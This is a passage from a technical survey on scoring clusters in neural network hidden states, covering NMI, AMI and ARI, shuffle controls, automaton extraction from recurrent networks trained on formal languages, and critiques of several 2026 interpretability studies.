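Each of the four clusters contains only one digit, so homogeneity is 1. The clusters are equally large, so H(K) = 2. Knowing the digit narrows the four clusters to two, so H(K|C) = 1. Completeness is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and the V-measure is 2 × 1 × 0.5/1.5 = 0.67.

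When all labels are equally common, homogeneity equals 1 minus the weighted ambiguity. When labels are uneven, the two values can differ widely. Suppose 95% of states carry the label "no rule broken". A clustering unrelated to this variable has a homogeneity of 0, but its purity of 0.95 and weighted ambiguity of 0.29 would suggest a good match.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) is built from the same quantities. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about the label that comes from knowing the cluster:

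MI = H(C) − H(C|K)

NMI = MI / mean(H(C), H(K))

For the two clusters, MI = 1 − 1 = 0, so NMI is 0. For the four, MI = 1 − 0 = 1 and NMI = 1/1.5 = 0.67. This equals the V-measure. According to the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, the two measures are always equal when NMI uses the arithmetic mean.

Some researchers use a different mean to normalise mutual information. The four clusters score 0.71 with the geometric mean, 0.5 with the larger entropy, and 1, the maximum, with the smaller entropy. According to scikit-learn, no firm rule favours one choice, so an NMI score is hard to compare with others unless its normaliser is reported.

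Splitting a cluster never lowers homogeneity but usually lowers completeness, so NMI penalises extra clusters, though only mildly. Eight clusters of one state each have H(K) = 3, which gives a completeness of 0.33 and an NMI of 0.5.

### Correcting for chance

An NMI of 0.5 is too high for a clustering that puts each of the eight states in its own cluster. Small clusters are often pure by chance, so even random labels produce some mutual information. If an analyst repeatedly shuffles the digits among the states and keeps the clusters fixed, the average NMI is 0.11 for two equal clusters, 0.29 for four and 0.5 for eight.

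Rosenberg and Hirschberg argue that their scores can be compared across any clusterings because the formulas do not depend on the number of states or clusters. That is true of the formulas, but the scores expected by chance do depend on those numbers. A correction for chance gives random agreement a fixed expected score, usually 0. *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014) sets out the usual form:

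adjusted score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) applies this adjustment to MI, with mean(H(C), H(K)) as the maximum. The expected value is the average MI over all shuffles of the assignments that keep group sizes fixed, which *FastAMI* (2023) calls the random permutation model.

There are 70 ways to place four 4s among eight states. For the two clusters, 2 of these ways separate the digits perfectly, with an MI of 1. Another 32 put three of one digit and one of the other in each cluster, with an MI of 0.19. The remaining 36 split both digits evenly, with an MI of 0. The expected MI is therefore (2 × 1 + 32 × 0.19)/70 ≈ 0.115, and:

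AMI = (0 − 0.115)/(1 − 0.115) ≈ −0.13

For the four clusters, two randomly chosen states have the same digit with probability 3/7, so on average three-sevenths of the clusters are pure. The expected MI is 3/7 ≈ 0.43, and:

AMI = (1 − 0.43)/(1.5 − 0.43) ≈ 0.53

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of states instead. Let T be the number of all pairs, b the number that share a cluster, d the number that share a label, and a the number that share both. By chance, about bd/T pairs would share both, so:

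ARI = (a − bd/T) / ((b + d)/2 − bd/T)

Eight states form 28 pairs, of which 12 share a digit. In the two-cluster grouping, 12 pairs share a cluster, and 4 of those also share a digit. The number expected by chance is 12 × 12/28 = 5.14, so ARI = (4 − 5.14)/(12 − 5.14) ≈ −0.17. In the four-cluster grouping, 4 pairs share a cluster, and all 4 also share a digit. The number expected by chance is 4 × 12/28 = 1.71, so ARI = (4 − 1.71)/(8 − 1.71) ≈ 0.36.

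| Score against digit | Two clusters, by iteration | Four clusters, by digit and iteration | Eight clusters, one state each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted ambiguity (0 is best) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homogeneity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| NMI, equal to V-measure | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| AMI | −0.13 | 0.53 | 0 |
| ARI | −0.17 | 0.36 | 0 |

The scores are negative because the two clusters split each digit exactly in half, whereas random labels often split digits unevenly and so match digit slightly better on average. The same two clusters score 1 against iteration on purity, NMI, AMI and ARI, so a low score against one variable does not mean that a clustering is poor.

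ARI scores the four clusters lower than AMI does because 8 of the 12 pairs that share a digit are in different clusters. It also gives large clusters more influence, since a cluster of 1,000 states contains 499,500 pairs, while a hundred clusters of ten contain a total of 4,500. Scores between 0 and 1 are hard to interpret for either metric. Rosenberg and Hirschberg cite Marina Meilă's doubt about whether adjusted pair-counting scores behave linearly, so an ARI of 0.4 may not mean twice the agreement of 0.2.

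Chance inflates MI less in larger samples. With 800 states in the same proportions, the four clusters have an expected MI of about 0.003 bits, and their AMI rises to 0.67, the same as their NMI. The scikit-learn documentation suggests that analysts can safely ignore this effect with more than 1,000 samples and fewer than 10 clusters. That advice assumes independent samples, but hidden states from one trajectory depend on each other.

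### Choosing between ambiguity and NMI

Muškardin and colleagues preferred ambiguity to NMI because a perfect clustering with a few clusters too many can have a lower NMI than a smaller clustering that makes mistakes. A larger version of the example confirms this. Take 800 states, half of them 4s and half 7s, and compare the four pure clusters with two clusters that separate the digits but misplace 5% of each:

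| | Weighted ambiguity | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, all pure | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Two clusters, 5% misplaced | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

NMI and ARI both rank the clustering with mistakes above the pure one, despite ARI's correction for chance. Ambiguity ranks the pure one higher, which is the right order for Muškardin and colleagues' purpose of reading an automaton off the clusters. An analyst can later merge two clusters that stand for the same automaton state, but a cluster that mixes two states loses the distinction between them. Muškardin and colleagues' hand-built networks also show that extra clusters can correctly describe how a network works.

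The opposite problem is that tiny clusters are trivially pure. In the same experiments, mean shift with a narrow bandwidth almost always reached zero ambiguity, but found up to 1,500 clusters in about 2,500 states. Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge that such clusters hardly group anything and that this weakens their result. Ambiguity is informative only when read together with the number of clusters, which the paper reports separately.

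Testing on new puzzles only partly solves the problem. An analyst could label each cluster using half of the puzzles, assign the states from the other half to their nearest clusters, and measure purity on that second half. But with one state per cluster, this procedure becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. A high score would then show that neighbouring states tend to share a digit, but not that the states form groups.

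For a recursive network, it is most useful to report homogeneity, completeness and the number of clusters, along with AMI or ARI. High homogeneity with low completeness suggests that the clusters follow both the variable and a second one, which the analyst can then look for. A reader given only an NMI of 0.67 could not tell this case from one in which the clusters are slightly mixed.

### Shuffles that respect trajectories

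AMI and ARI correct for the agreement expected if labels were shuffled freely among all states. This baseline is too easy to beat when states come in trajectories, because successive states of one cell are often nearly identical and usually have the same label.

Suppose the eight states form four clusters, each of which holds one cell at both iterations. Such clusters could arise if every cell had a signature unrelated to its digit. Each cluster is still pure, since a cell's correct digit does not change between iterations. The contingency table and the scores, including the AMI of 0.53, are the same as for the original four clusters.

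The analyst can show this by shuffling the digits among the four cells, giving both states of a cell the same new digit. Every such shuffle again produces four pure clusters, so the expected MI equals the observed MI of 1 and the adjusted score falls to 0.

For the original clusters, one for each combination of digit and iteration, the same shuffle gives a less drastic result. There are six ways to give two of the four cells a 4 and the others a 7, and two of these reproduce the perfect purity. Free shuffling reproduces it in 6 of 70 cases. The match might be genuine, but four trajectories are too few to tell, and counting them as eight states made the evidence look stronger than it was.

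The right way to shuffle labels depends on the variable. For a property of a whole puzzle, such as difficulty, the analyst swaps labels between puzzles and gives every state of a puzzle the same new label. The digits in a Sudoku constrain each other, so it is better to swap whole solution grids between puzzles. Each cell then receives the digit from the same position in another puzzle, at every iteration. If the score barely drops, the clusters reflect something common to all puzzles, such as position, rather than the digits of the particular puzzle. For a label that changes over time, such as whether a cell's current answer is correct, the analyst should move the whole sequence of labels from one trajectory to another.

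These shuffles matter most in large datasets. With 1.3 million cell states, the usual correction for chance is close to zero, even though the states come from only 1,000 Sudokus.

### Conditioning on a correlated variable

Clusters can match a variable far better than chance because they follow a different variable that is correlated with it. Suppose an analyst saves one pooled state for each of 100 puzzles at the first iteration and another at the last. The network has solved 10 puzzles at the first iteration and 90 at the last. A clustering that separates the states only by iteration will match the variable "solved" with a purity of 0.9, an NMI of 0.53 and an ARI of 0.64.

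To remove the influence of iteration, the analyst computes the agreement separately at each iteration and averages the results. With Z as the variable held fixed, the conditional mutual information is:

MI(C, K | Z) = Σ_z p(z) MI(C, K | Z = z)

In this example, all states from one iteration are in the same cluster, so the clusters give no information about which puzzles are solved at that iteration, and the conditional MI is 0. A shuffle can also control for iteration if it exchanges labels only between states from the same iteration.

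Conditioning on iteration also resolves an ambiguity in the eight-state table, where the four clusters have the same NMI with iteration as with digit. Iterations 1 and 2 each contain only two of these clusters, which separate the digits perfectly, so the NMI with digit is 1 within each iteration. Grouping the states into two clusters by iteration instead gives an NMI with digit of 0 in both.

The method needs cases in which the two variables do not change together. If the analyst collected states only from the first and last iterations, and every puzzle was unsolved at the first and solved at the last, no calculation could separate "solved" from "late". The analyst would have to collect states from more iterations, or from harder puzzles that the network solves at different times.

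### Untrained networks and raw inputs

The clusters of an untrained network may already match the current symbol or the clue digits quite well, so the analyst should compare the trained network with an untrained one. Elman's study lacked this control. The analyst should use the same inputs, preparation and number of clusters for both, and repeat the test with several sets of random weights.

Muškardin and colleagues come close to this control by tracking ambiguity during training. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87, −0.96 and −0.9 for three types of recurrent network. This is good evidence that training improves the match. But the correlations don't give the level of ambiguity before training, which a reader would need to judge how much of the final score is due to learning.

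Clustering the raw input, as Chater and Conkey in effect did for Elman's word trees, needs some care in Sudoku. The inputs for blank cells differ only in position, so clustering single-cell inputs will almost certainly fail to find the missing digits. A stronger baseline describes each blank cell by the digits already in its row, column and box. These rule out some candidates, so clusters of the descriptions should match the missing digit to some extent before the network runs any iterations.

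The controls test different things, so a clustering can pass one and fail another. For example, an untrained network may have no clusters by digit while the clue-based description does. In that case, the network has learned something from training, but its clusters may reflect only one round of elimination.

### Solutions grouped by approach or by topic

Two studies from 2026 show how some of these controls work in practice. Both concern ordinary language models, so only their methods, not their findings, carry over to recursive networks.

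Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, had eight models solve 3,800 problems from five collections. They fed each solution back through the model and recorded three numbers for each of its modules. Two measured the average size of the activations, and the third was that size multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions were to the module's weights. For each of the 40 combinations of model and collection, they grouped the solutions with k-means, using silhouette score to choose a number of clusters from 5 to 12.

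The clusters matched the topic labels of the problems poorly, with an ARI of 0.10. To check whether the method could find topics at all, Goudarzi and colleagues ran the same clustering on the word frequencies of the same written solutions, and the ARI was 0.38. This baseline shows that the pipeline can find topics when the features separate them, so the low score doesn't just reflect a method that is unable to find topics.

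Another measure is the share of clusters in which more than 70% of solutions have the same topic. This was 36.9% for activations and 81.8% for text. The GSM8K collection affects this comparison because all its problems have the same topic label, so any clustering of them has a purity of 1 and an ARI of 0. Without GSM8K, the share for activations drops to 22.0%.

The title makes a stronger claim than these scores support. The three numbers per module measure the size of activations, not their direction. A model could represent topic in the direction of its activations while their average size depended on something else. The result shows that topic does not organise these summaries, but it could still organise the activations themselves.

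To find out what the clusters did reflect, Goudarzi and colleagues gave two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster. Each model had to name a specific approach that at least four of the five followed. As controls, the models also received 80 bundles of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters in the same collection. Claude Opus 4.7 found a common approach in 82.2% of real clusters and 6.2% of control bundles, while GPT-5.4 found one in 77.3% and 11.2%.

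The control bundles address the worry that a language model will find a theme in anything. But the judging was only partly blind. Neither judge saw the other's verdicts, but each judge's prompt included a summary of the cluster's composition and the main labels of neighbouring clusters. The control is also weak, because random solutions from several clusters lack the similar activations of solutions close to the same centre. Five neighbours from anywhere in the space, including the border between two clusters, might share an approach just as often as five near a centre. The large gap therefore shows that solutions with similar activations tend to use similar approaches, but it is weaker evidence that the approaches form separate groups.

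The structural test has a related problem. In all 40 combinations, the real clusters had a higher silhouette score than 200 random partitions with the same cluster sizes, but the average score was low, at 0.204. K-means clusters would pass this test even if the data were a single cloud of points with no gaps. Artificial data without clusters would have been a better comparison.

In a final experiment, Goudarzi and colleagues changed the approach directly by asking for different solution methods for the same 50 problems, and compared the effect with that of rewording. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, different methods led to different clusters in 64% of problems, while 72% of reworded prompts stayed in the original cluster. The first figure counts problems and the second counts rewordings. Each problem had two rewordings, so the 28% that moved could have affected anywhere from 28% to 56% of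 problems. The gap between method and wording may therefore be smaller than it first appears for this model, although it is clearer for others, such as Ministral-8B, where the corresponding figures are 94% and 82%.

### Sentences grouped by their role in a decision

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the language model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a 9 × 9 grid described in text, where it had to collect a key and open a door to reach a goal. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers averaged its internal vectors over each sentence, reduced a sample of 25,000 sentences to 100 dimensions and used k-means to form 12 clusters. They also tried HDBSCAN, which found better-separated clusters but discarded 77.1% of the sentences as noise. An agreement score for the rest would have described only the densest regions.

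Separately, gpt-oss-20b labelled sentences by their function, such as reading the grid, solving or concluding. For the 20,366 sentences that had both a cluster and a label, the NMI was 0.131. The number of clusters cannot explain a score this low, because 12 equal clusters that each contained only one of four equally common labels would have an NMI of 0.72. Labelling errors probably explain some of the shortfall. On 152 sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand, gpt-oss-20b's precision was 0.91 for concluding but only 0.32 for checking earlier work.

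With so many sentences, 0.131 is well above what a free shuffle would give, so the clusters are somewhat related to function. The relation is too weak to justify naming the clusters after functions, and Okcu and colleagues sensibly refer to them by number.

The researchers also tested whether the numbered clusters were related to the turning point in each decision, after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. Because sentences differ depending on where they appear in a reasoning text, the researchers compared each turning-point sentence with one at a matching position from the same decision. Cluster 5 was the most common at the turning point, with 15.1% of sentences, but it also accounted for 13.5% of the matched sentences. Cluster 10 accounted for 14.0% of turning-point sentences and 5.9% of matched sentences, a difference that position does not explain.

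Okcu and colleagues used a shuffle to test a related question, whether some clusters are more common where the preferred move changes. They shuffled these changes within each decision, so differences between decisions could not produce a match. Clusters 6 and 10 were each about 1.6 times as common at real changes as at shuffled ones. But this control may not remove the effect of position in the reasoning. The preferred move changes much more often early in the reasoning, and cluster 6 is also more common before the preferred move settles than after it, so the link between them could partly reflect that both tend to occur early. Shuffling each change only within the same tenth of the reasoning would test this.

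## Networks trained on formal languages, where the right clusters are known

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. The rule determines which strings a recogniser must tell apart internally and which it may treat as the same. Analysts can therefore compare the clusters in a trained network's hidden states with a correct answer, which they rarely have for ordinary text.

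### The parity machine and the clustering hypothesis

The standard recogniser for such a language is a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the next state for every state and input symbol, and a set F of accepting states. The automaton that checks for an even number of 1s, usually called the parity machine, has two states:

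Q = {even, odd}, q₀ = even, F = {even}

δ(even, 0) = even, δ(even, 1) = odd

δ(odd, 0) = odd, δ(odd, 1) = even

A string belongs to the language if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. Languages that some finite automaton can recognise are called regular.

Two states are equivalent if every continuation produces the same outputs from both. An automaton is minimal if no two of its states are equivalent. The strings 1 and 010 both lead to "odd", so any symbols that follow will produce the same outputs after either string.

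Much of the work on recurrent networks assumes that a trained network's hidden states form clusters, and that the states in a cluster have a similar meaning. Muškardin and colleagues call this the "clustering hypothesis". For a regular language, it means precisely that strings leading to the same automaton state should put the network into nearby hidden states, separate from those for other automaton states.

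A network with perfect accuracy must give different hidden states to strings with different futures, or it would give both the same outputs. But it doesn't have to place strings with the same future close together. *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989) reported that a network's hidden patterns came to correspond to the nodes of the grammar when it had as few hidden units as possible, but that a network could recognise the grammar perfectly without this correspondence.

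### Why parity can produce four clusters

A one-layer Elman network cannot solve parity with two tight clusters, even though the parity machine has only two states. Each hidden unit adds a contribution from the previous state to one from the current symbol, then applies an increasing function. Suppose there were two clusters, E for even and O for odd, and take a unit that is low in E and high in O. The clusters contribute e and o to this unit's total, and the symbols 0 and 1 contribute z and w. The unit must be low after (E, 0) and (O, 1), where its totals are e + z and o + w, and high after (E, 1) and (O, 0), where they are e + w and o + z. Both pairs add up to e + o + z + w, so the two low totals can't both be smaller than both high ones.

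A network can get around this by also storing the last symbol. The hand-built networks of Muškardin and colleagues do this with one hidden unit for each transition of the automaton: (even, 0), (even, 1), (odd, 0) and (odd, 1). After each symbol, the unit for the transition just taken is close to 1 and the others are close to −1.

The following weights would do this. The previous hidden state contributes 2 to a unit if the automaton is now in that unit's starting state, and −2 otherwise. The current symbol contributes 0 if it is the unit's symbol, and −4 otherwise. One unit then has a total of 2, and the others have −2, −2 and −6. Multiplying all the weights by 3 and applying tanh pushes these values almost exactly to 1 and −1. The hidden states therefore form four tight clusters:

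| Cluster | Current state | Last symbol | Next cluster after 0 | Next cluster after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | even | 0 | A | B |
| B | odd | 1 | C | D |
| C | odd | 0 | C | D |
| D | even | 1 | A | B |

This table describes an automaton with four states, which Moore's reduction algorithm can shrink. The algorithm first groups clusters by their output, which gives {A, D} for even and {B, C} for odd. It then checks whether the members of each group move to the same groups after each symbol, and splits the group if they do not. A and D both move to A after 0 and to B after 1, while B and C both move to C after 0 and to D after 1. No split is needed, so the two groups are the two states of the parity machine.

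A network with two hidden units can have three clusters instead of four. For example, one unit might turn on if the count was odd or the new symbol is 1, and the other only if both are true. This network has one cluster for "odd" and two for "even". The number of clusters before merging therefore depends on the network, even though the task determines what remains afterward.

### From clusters to an automaton

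Giles and colleagues first proposed extracting automata by clustering hidden states in papers from 1991 and 1992, according to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), which extends the approach to transducers, automata that also produce output symbols. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) focuses on the quality of the extracted rules, because its algorithm can extract several different automata from the same network. An extracted automaton is therefore one possible description of the network, and the analyst has to justify choosing it.

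In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth trained networks of four or five hidden units on languages whose automata had two to seven states. The networks were second-order, meaning the current symbol selects which set of weights acts on the hidden state, so the argument against two clusters doesn't apply to them. To extract an automaton, they recorded the hidden states and ran k-means with more clusters than needed, such as 20. They found the transitions by setting the hidden state to the centre of a cluster, feeding the network a symbol and finding the centre nearest to the new hidden state. Moore's algorithm then reduced the result to the correct minimal automaton.

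This procedure always produces a deterministic automaton because it tests only the centre of each cluster. If half the members of a cluster moved to a different cluster after the same symbol, the table would not show it. Muškardin and colleagues instead recorded the clusters of successive hidden states while the network processed real strings, which shows when members of the same cluster move to different clusters after the same symbol.

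Extracted automata can also be more accurate than the networks they came from. Muškardin and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Q. Wang, Zhang and others in which the extracted rules classified long strings more accurately than the networks did. Such an automaton is useful as a recogniser, but it doesn't fully explain what the network does, because it leaves out whatever causes the network's extra errors.

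Zeng and colleagues found one source of such errors. In 14 of 15 trained networks, the clusters began to merge on long strings and eventually became indistinguishable. One network was trained on strings of up to 15 symbols, and its hidden states formed well-separated clusters on those strings. On strings of up to 50 symbols, the states drifted into the space between clusters. An automaton extracted from the short strings would have described the network's behaviour correctly on those strings but not on longer ones.

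They remedied this by rounding the hidden values before feeding them back, to 0.8 if they were at least 0.5 and to 0.2 otherwise. Rounding only after training reduced accuracy on the training strings from 100% to 85%, because the learned clusters were not where rounding would put them. When they also rounded during training, learning took about 30% more passes through the data, but the states stayed fixed for strings of any length. For the language of strings without 000, the network used six distinct states, which reduced to the correct four.

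### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that clustering can make a continuous system look like a finite automaton when it is not one. He was not persuaded by the networks with rounded states either, since only a step function makes those states discrete, as in a digital circuit.

His main argument concerns chaotic systems, in which small differences between states grow exponentially. One of his examples is the rule x → 2x mod 1, which doubles a number and keeps only the fractional part. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into three equal regions A, B and C, and start from 0.10 and 0.11, which are both in A:

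| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (A) | 0.20 (A) | 0.40 (B) | 0.80 (C) | 0.60 (B) |
| 0.11 (A) | 0.22 (A) | 0.44 (B) | 0.88 (C) | 0.76 (C) |

The two numbers pass through the same regions for three steps and then separate. An analyst who recorded only the regions would conclude that C sometimes leads to B and sometimes back to C, although the rule is deterministic. Smaller regions would only delay the split. Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network with three hidden units. He started it from 1,000 states within a radius of 0.01, and after 50 iterations they had spread over the full range of states the network visits.

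Kolen also argued that the choice of regions can change how complex a system appears. For example, a dot might move around a circle at constant speed while an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right or the left. Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. If the observer collects these sequences from dots moving at many different speeds, a recogniser for the resulting language would have to count r's without limit, which no finite automaton can do. If the observer uses three regions instead of two, the language belongs to an even more complex class, although the dots' motion is unchanged.

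This second example has a weakness, because the unlimited counting comes from pooling dots of many speeds. A single dot at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of sequence when there are two regions. The chaos example doesn't have this weakness, but it uses systems that Kolen chose for their instability. An analyst can test whether a trained network behaves like them. If all the members of a cluster move to the same cluster after the same symbol, and this still holds on strings far longer than those in training, the objection is much weaker.

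### Clusters in networks that have learned nothing

Another problem is that recurrent networks can form meaningful clusters before any training. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain why. Researchers usually start training from small random weights, and with small enough weights each symbol pulls any two hidden states closer together. If x and y are two states and f is the update for some symbol, then

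|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C |x − y|, for some C below 1.

Suppose two strings end in the same L symbols. Each shared symbol multiplies the distance between the two hidden states by at most C. In a network of N units with values between 0 and 1, no two states are more than √N apart, so the final distance is at most Cᴸ√N. With 16 units and C = 0.5, two states can be up to 4 apart, but after five shared symbols they are at most 0.125 apart. The hidden states therefore group by the most recent symbol, then within each group by the symbol before it, and so on.

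To measure how useful these groups are, Tiňo and colleagues clustered the hidden states with k-means and counted which symbol tended to follow each cluster. They used the counts to predict the next symbol in two kinds of sequence, each with four different symbols. The first came from the fluctuations of a laser. The second consisted of nested strings such as 1243, in which every 1 must later be matched by a 3 and every 2 by a 4, in reverse order. The score is the average surprise at the actual next symbol, where 0 means perfect prediction and 1 means no better than guessing evenly among the four symbols:

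| Predictor | Laser | Nested strings |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model using recent symbols only | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from an untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from a trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Output of the trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser sequence, clusters from an untrained network improve on guessing by 97% as much as clusters from a trained network do. On the nested strings, the figure is 65%, because matching the symbols there requires a longer memory. The trained network comes close to the lowest possible score for the nested strings, which is about 0.48.

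These results make clusters weaker evidence of learning for any language in which the last few symbols usually determine the automaton state. In the language of strings without 000, for instance, the state depends only on how many 0s the string ends with, provided that 000 has not yet appeared. An untrained network already groups its hidden states in much the same way.

Two strings can share their last ten symbols and still have opposite parities because of a single earlier 1. An untrained network puts such strings close together, so clusters that separate them must come from training. Before interpreting a match between clusters and automaton states, an analyst can check how well the last few symbols alone predict the state.

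### A test on 1,350 networks

Muškardin and colleagues ran the largest test of the hypothesis. They used 59 regular languages, five from earlier studies and 54 from randomly generated automata with up to 12 states. For each language, they trained Elman networks with two activation functions and two types of gated network, LSTMs and GRUs, which have extra units that control what the hidden state keeps. They trained each type at three sizes, twice per size, for a total of 1,416 networks, and analysed the 1,350 that reached at least 80% accuracy.

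The training data were 50,000 random strings of up to 15 symbols. The researchers then ran each network in step with the correct automaton on 2,000 more strings. This gave about 10,000 different hidden states, each labelled with an automaton state.

They first tested whether flat boundaries could separate the automaton states. Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on the labels, separated them perfectly in 91% of the networks, and linear discriminant analysis, a similar method, did so in 74%. This shows that the hidden states encode the automaton state in a simple form, but not that they form clusters, because a flat boundary can also cleanly divide a continuous cloud.

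The clustering algorithms did not receive the labels. In the table, n is the number of states in the minimal automaton, and a perfect clustering is one in which every cluster contains only a single automaton state:

| Method | Perfect clusterings | Mean weighted ambiguity | Mean number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, n clusters | 4% | 0.40 | 8.5 |
| K-means, 2n clusters | 15% | 0.20 | 16 |
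| K-means, 4n clusters | 32% | 0.07 | 33 |
| K-means, 8n clusters | 58% | 0.02 | 67 |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 47% | 0.05 | 99 |
| Mean shift, an eighth of the default bandwidth | 99% | 0.005 | 391 |

The strictest version of the hypothesis, with one cluster for each automaton state, almost always fails. K-means with the correct number of clusters produced a perfect result in only 4% of networks. The results improve with more clusters, as the four-cluster parity network suggests they should. The automata that Muškardin and colleagues extracted from perfect clusterings had more states than necessary, and minimising them gave the correct automaton.

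K-means with 8n clusters gives the most informative result. It groups 10,000 states into 67 clusters, or about 150 states per cluster, which is still a substantial reduction. However, 42% of the networks did not have a perfect clustering, and the worst-case ambiguity was 0.67. Mean shift's 99% is much less informative, because its clusters held only about six states each on average. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on the clustering hypothesis alone in safety-critical applications.

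Tiňo and colleagues' findings also raise the question of how much training contributed to the 58%. With a two-symbol alphabet, 64 clusters are enough to give every possible six-symbol ending its own cluster. If those six symbols usually determine the automaton state, an untrained network might score well too. Ambiguity fell during training, which suggests that learning contributes something.

Among the network types, GRUs gave the clearest clusters and Elman networks with an unbounded activation function gave the most ambiguous. In a second experiment, the researchers took networks built by hand to implement an automaton, added noise to the weights and retrained them. K-means with 8n clusters gave perfect results for 90 of the 95 networks that reached perfect accuracy. Mean shift with the narrowest bandwidth now found an average of only 36 clusters, also without ambiguity. Tight clusters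 on this scale are good evidence of discrete states, but these networks had them before training. The experiment therefore shows that training can restore such clusters, but doesn't show that it usually creates them.

An earlier study by Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), which Muškardin and colleagues summarise, looked for functions that map the hidden states of Elman networks to automaton states. Simple linear functions worked, but sometimes only after the researchers had merged several automaton states into one group. A machine built from such groups may be nondeterministic, because states in the same group can lead to different groups after the same symbol. A clean mapping to coarse groups is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since the language may require the distinctions it drops.

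### Whether displaced states return

If clusters act as the states of an automaton, a hidden state pushed slightly away from its cluster should return. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, tested this in Elman networks with 20 hidden units. During training, they added random noise to the input of each unit, in proportion to the unit's previous value.

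The noise drives the units towards 1 or −1, the ends of their range, because their outputs are most reliable there. When the total input to a tanh unit is near 0, a disturbance of 0.1 changes its output by about 0.1. When the total is 3, the same disturbance changes the output by only about 0.001.

In a network trained on Tomita 3, one of seven small languages that researchers often use as tests, only four of the 20 units stayed active. The hidden states formed eight compact clusters, which reduced to the correct five-state minimal automaton. Another network, trained to add numbers in base 4, formed 14 clusters. Only one of its units fed back into the hidden layer, and Oliva and Lago-Fernández suggest that this unit stores the carry, the only information the task requires the network to keep from one digit to the next.

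The researchers then started networks at a cluster, added random noise to the hidden state and fed in more symbols. Within a few steps, the noisy states gathered at the centre of the correct next cluster. The networks also remained fully accurate on strings of a million symbols, although no training string was longer than 100 symbols and one of the languages required them to remember the first symbol throughout.

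That last result distinguishes these networks from untrained ones. An untrained network brings all states closer together, so it gradually loses information about everything except recent symbols. To retain information about the first symbol, a network must shrink differences within each cluster while keeping the clusters apart. Oliva and Lago-Fernández's networks did both, which is a strong reply to Kolen, but only for these networks, because the training noise was meant to encourage this behaviour. Zeng and colleagues' networks, trained without noise, mostly failed on strings of 50 symbols.

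### When the right structure is continuous

No finite set of clusters is correct for a language that is not regular. Recognising any number of a's followed by the same number of b's, for example, requires a count with no upper limit. Recurrent networks can learn such languages, as Wiles, Blair and Bodén discuss in *Representation Beyond Finite States*.

Prediction under uncertainty provides another case. Suppose a source has two hidden modes, A and B, and switches between them with probability 0.1 at each step. In mode A, it produces a 1 with probability 0.8, and in mode B with probability 0.2. A predictor cannot observe the mode, so the best it can do is keep track of the probability of A, which is called its belief state. If this starts at 0.5 and the first symbol is 1, Bayes' rule gives

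0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

After allowing for a possible switch, the probability of A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the next symbol is also 1, it rises to 0.84, and if the next symbol is 0, it falls to 0.43. Different probabilities lead to different predictions, so none of these belief states are equivalent, and longer strings keep producing new ones. The correct structure is a line from "certainly B" to "certainly A". With three hidden modes it would be a triangle, and with four a tetrahedron. These shapes are called simplices.

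K-means would still divide the line into segments, which an analyst could name "probably A", "unsure" and "probably B". Scoring these clusters against the true mode would be misleading, because even an ideal predictor is often uncertain about the mode, so its clusters would be impure even if it made no mistakes. The clusters should be compared with the calculated probabilities instead.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) builds on Shai and colleagues (2024), who found such simplexes in transformers trained on sequences from hidden sources like this one. Although these were transformers rather than recursive networks, the lesson about clustering applies to both. Levinson first tested his method on a small transformer whose training data combined five hidden sources. The method recovered all five, and the recovered coordinates explained on average 61% of the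 variation in the true beliefs.

He then searched for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text, and selected 13 groups of features that seemed to form simplexes. If a group represents a mixture of possibilities, the position within its simplex should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 passed this test on at least one of two sets of examples, while none of three randomly assembled groups did.

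This evidence is thin, because all three random groups would still fail about 29% of the time if passing had nothing to do with whether a group was real or random. A position calculated from many features may also predict better than one feature only because it combines more information, even if it isn't a set of probabilities. Levinson calls the results preliminary. The hidden sources of natural text are unknown, so there are no correct beliefs to compare the positions with.

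### Parity in a looped transformer

Most of this work concerns networks that receive one symbol per iteration. A looped transformer receives the whole string at the start, so it might solve parity differently. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, trained one with a single repeated block on strings of up to 21 bits, reading its answer after n iterations for a string of n bits. It was still 100% accurate on strings of 40 bits.

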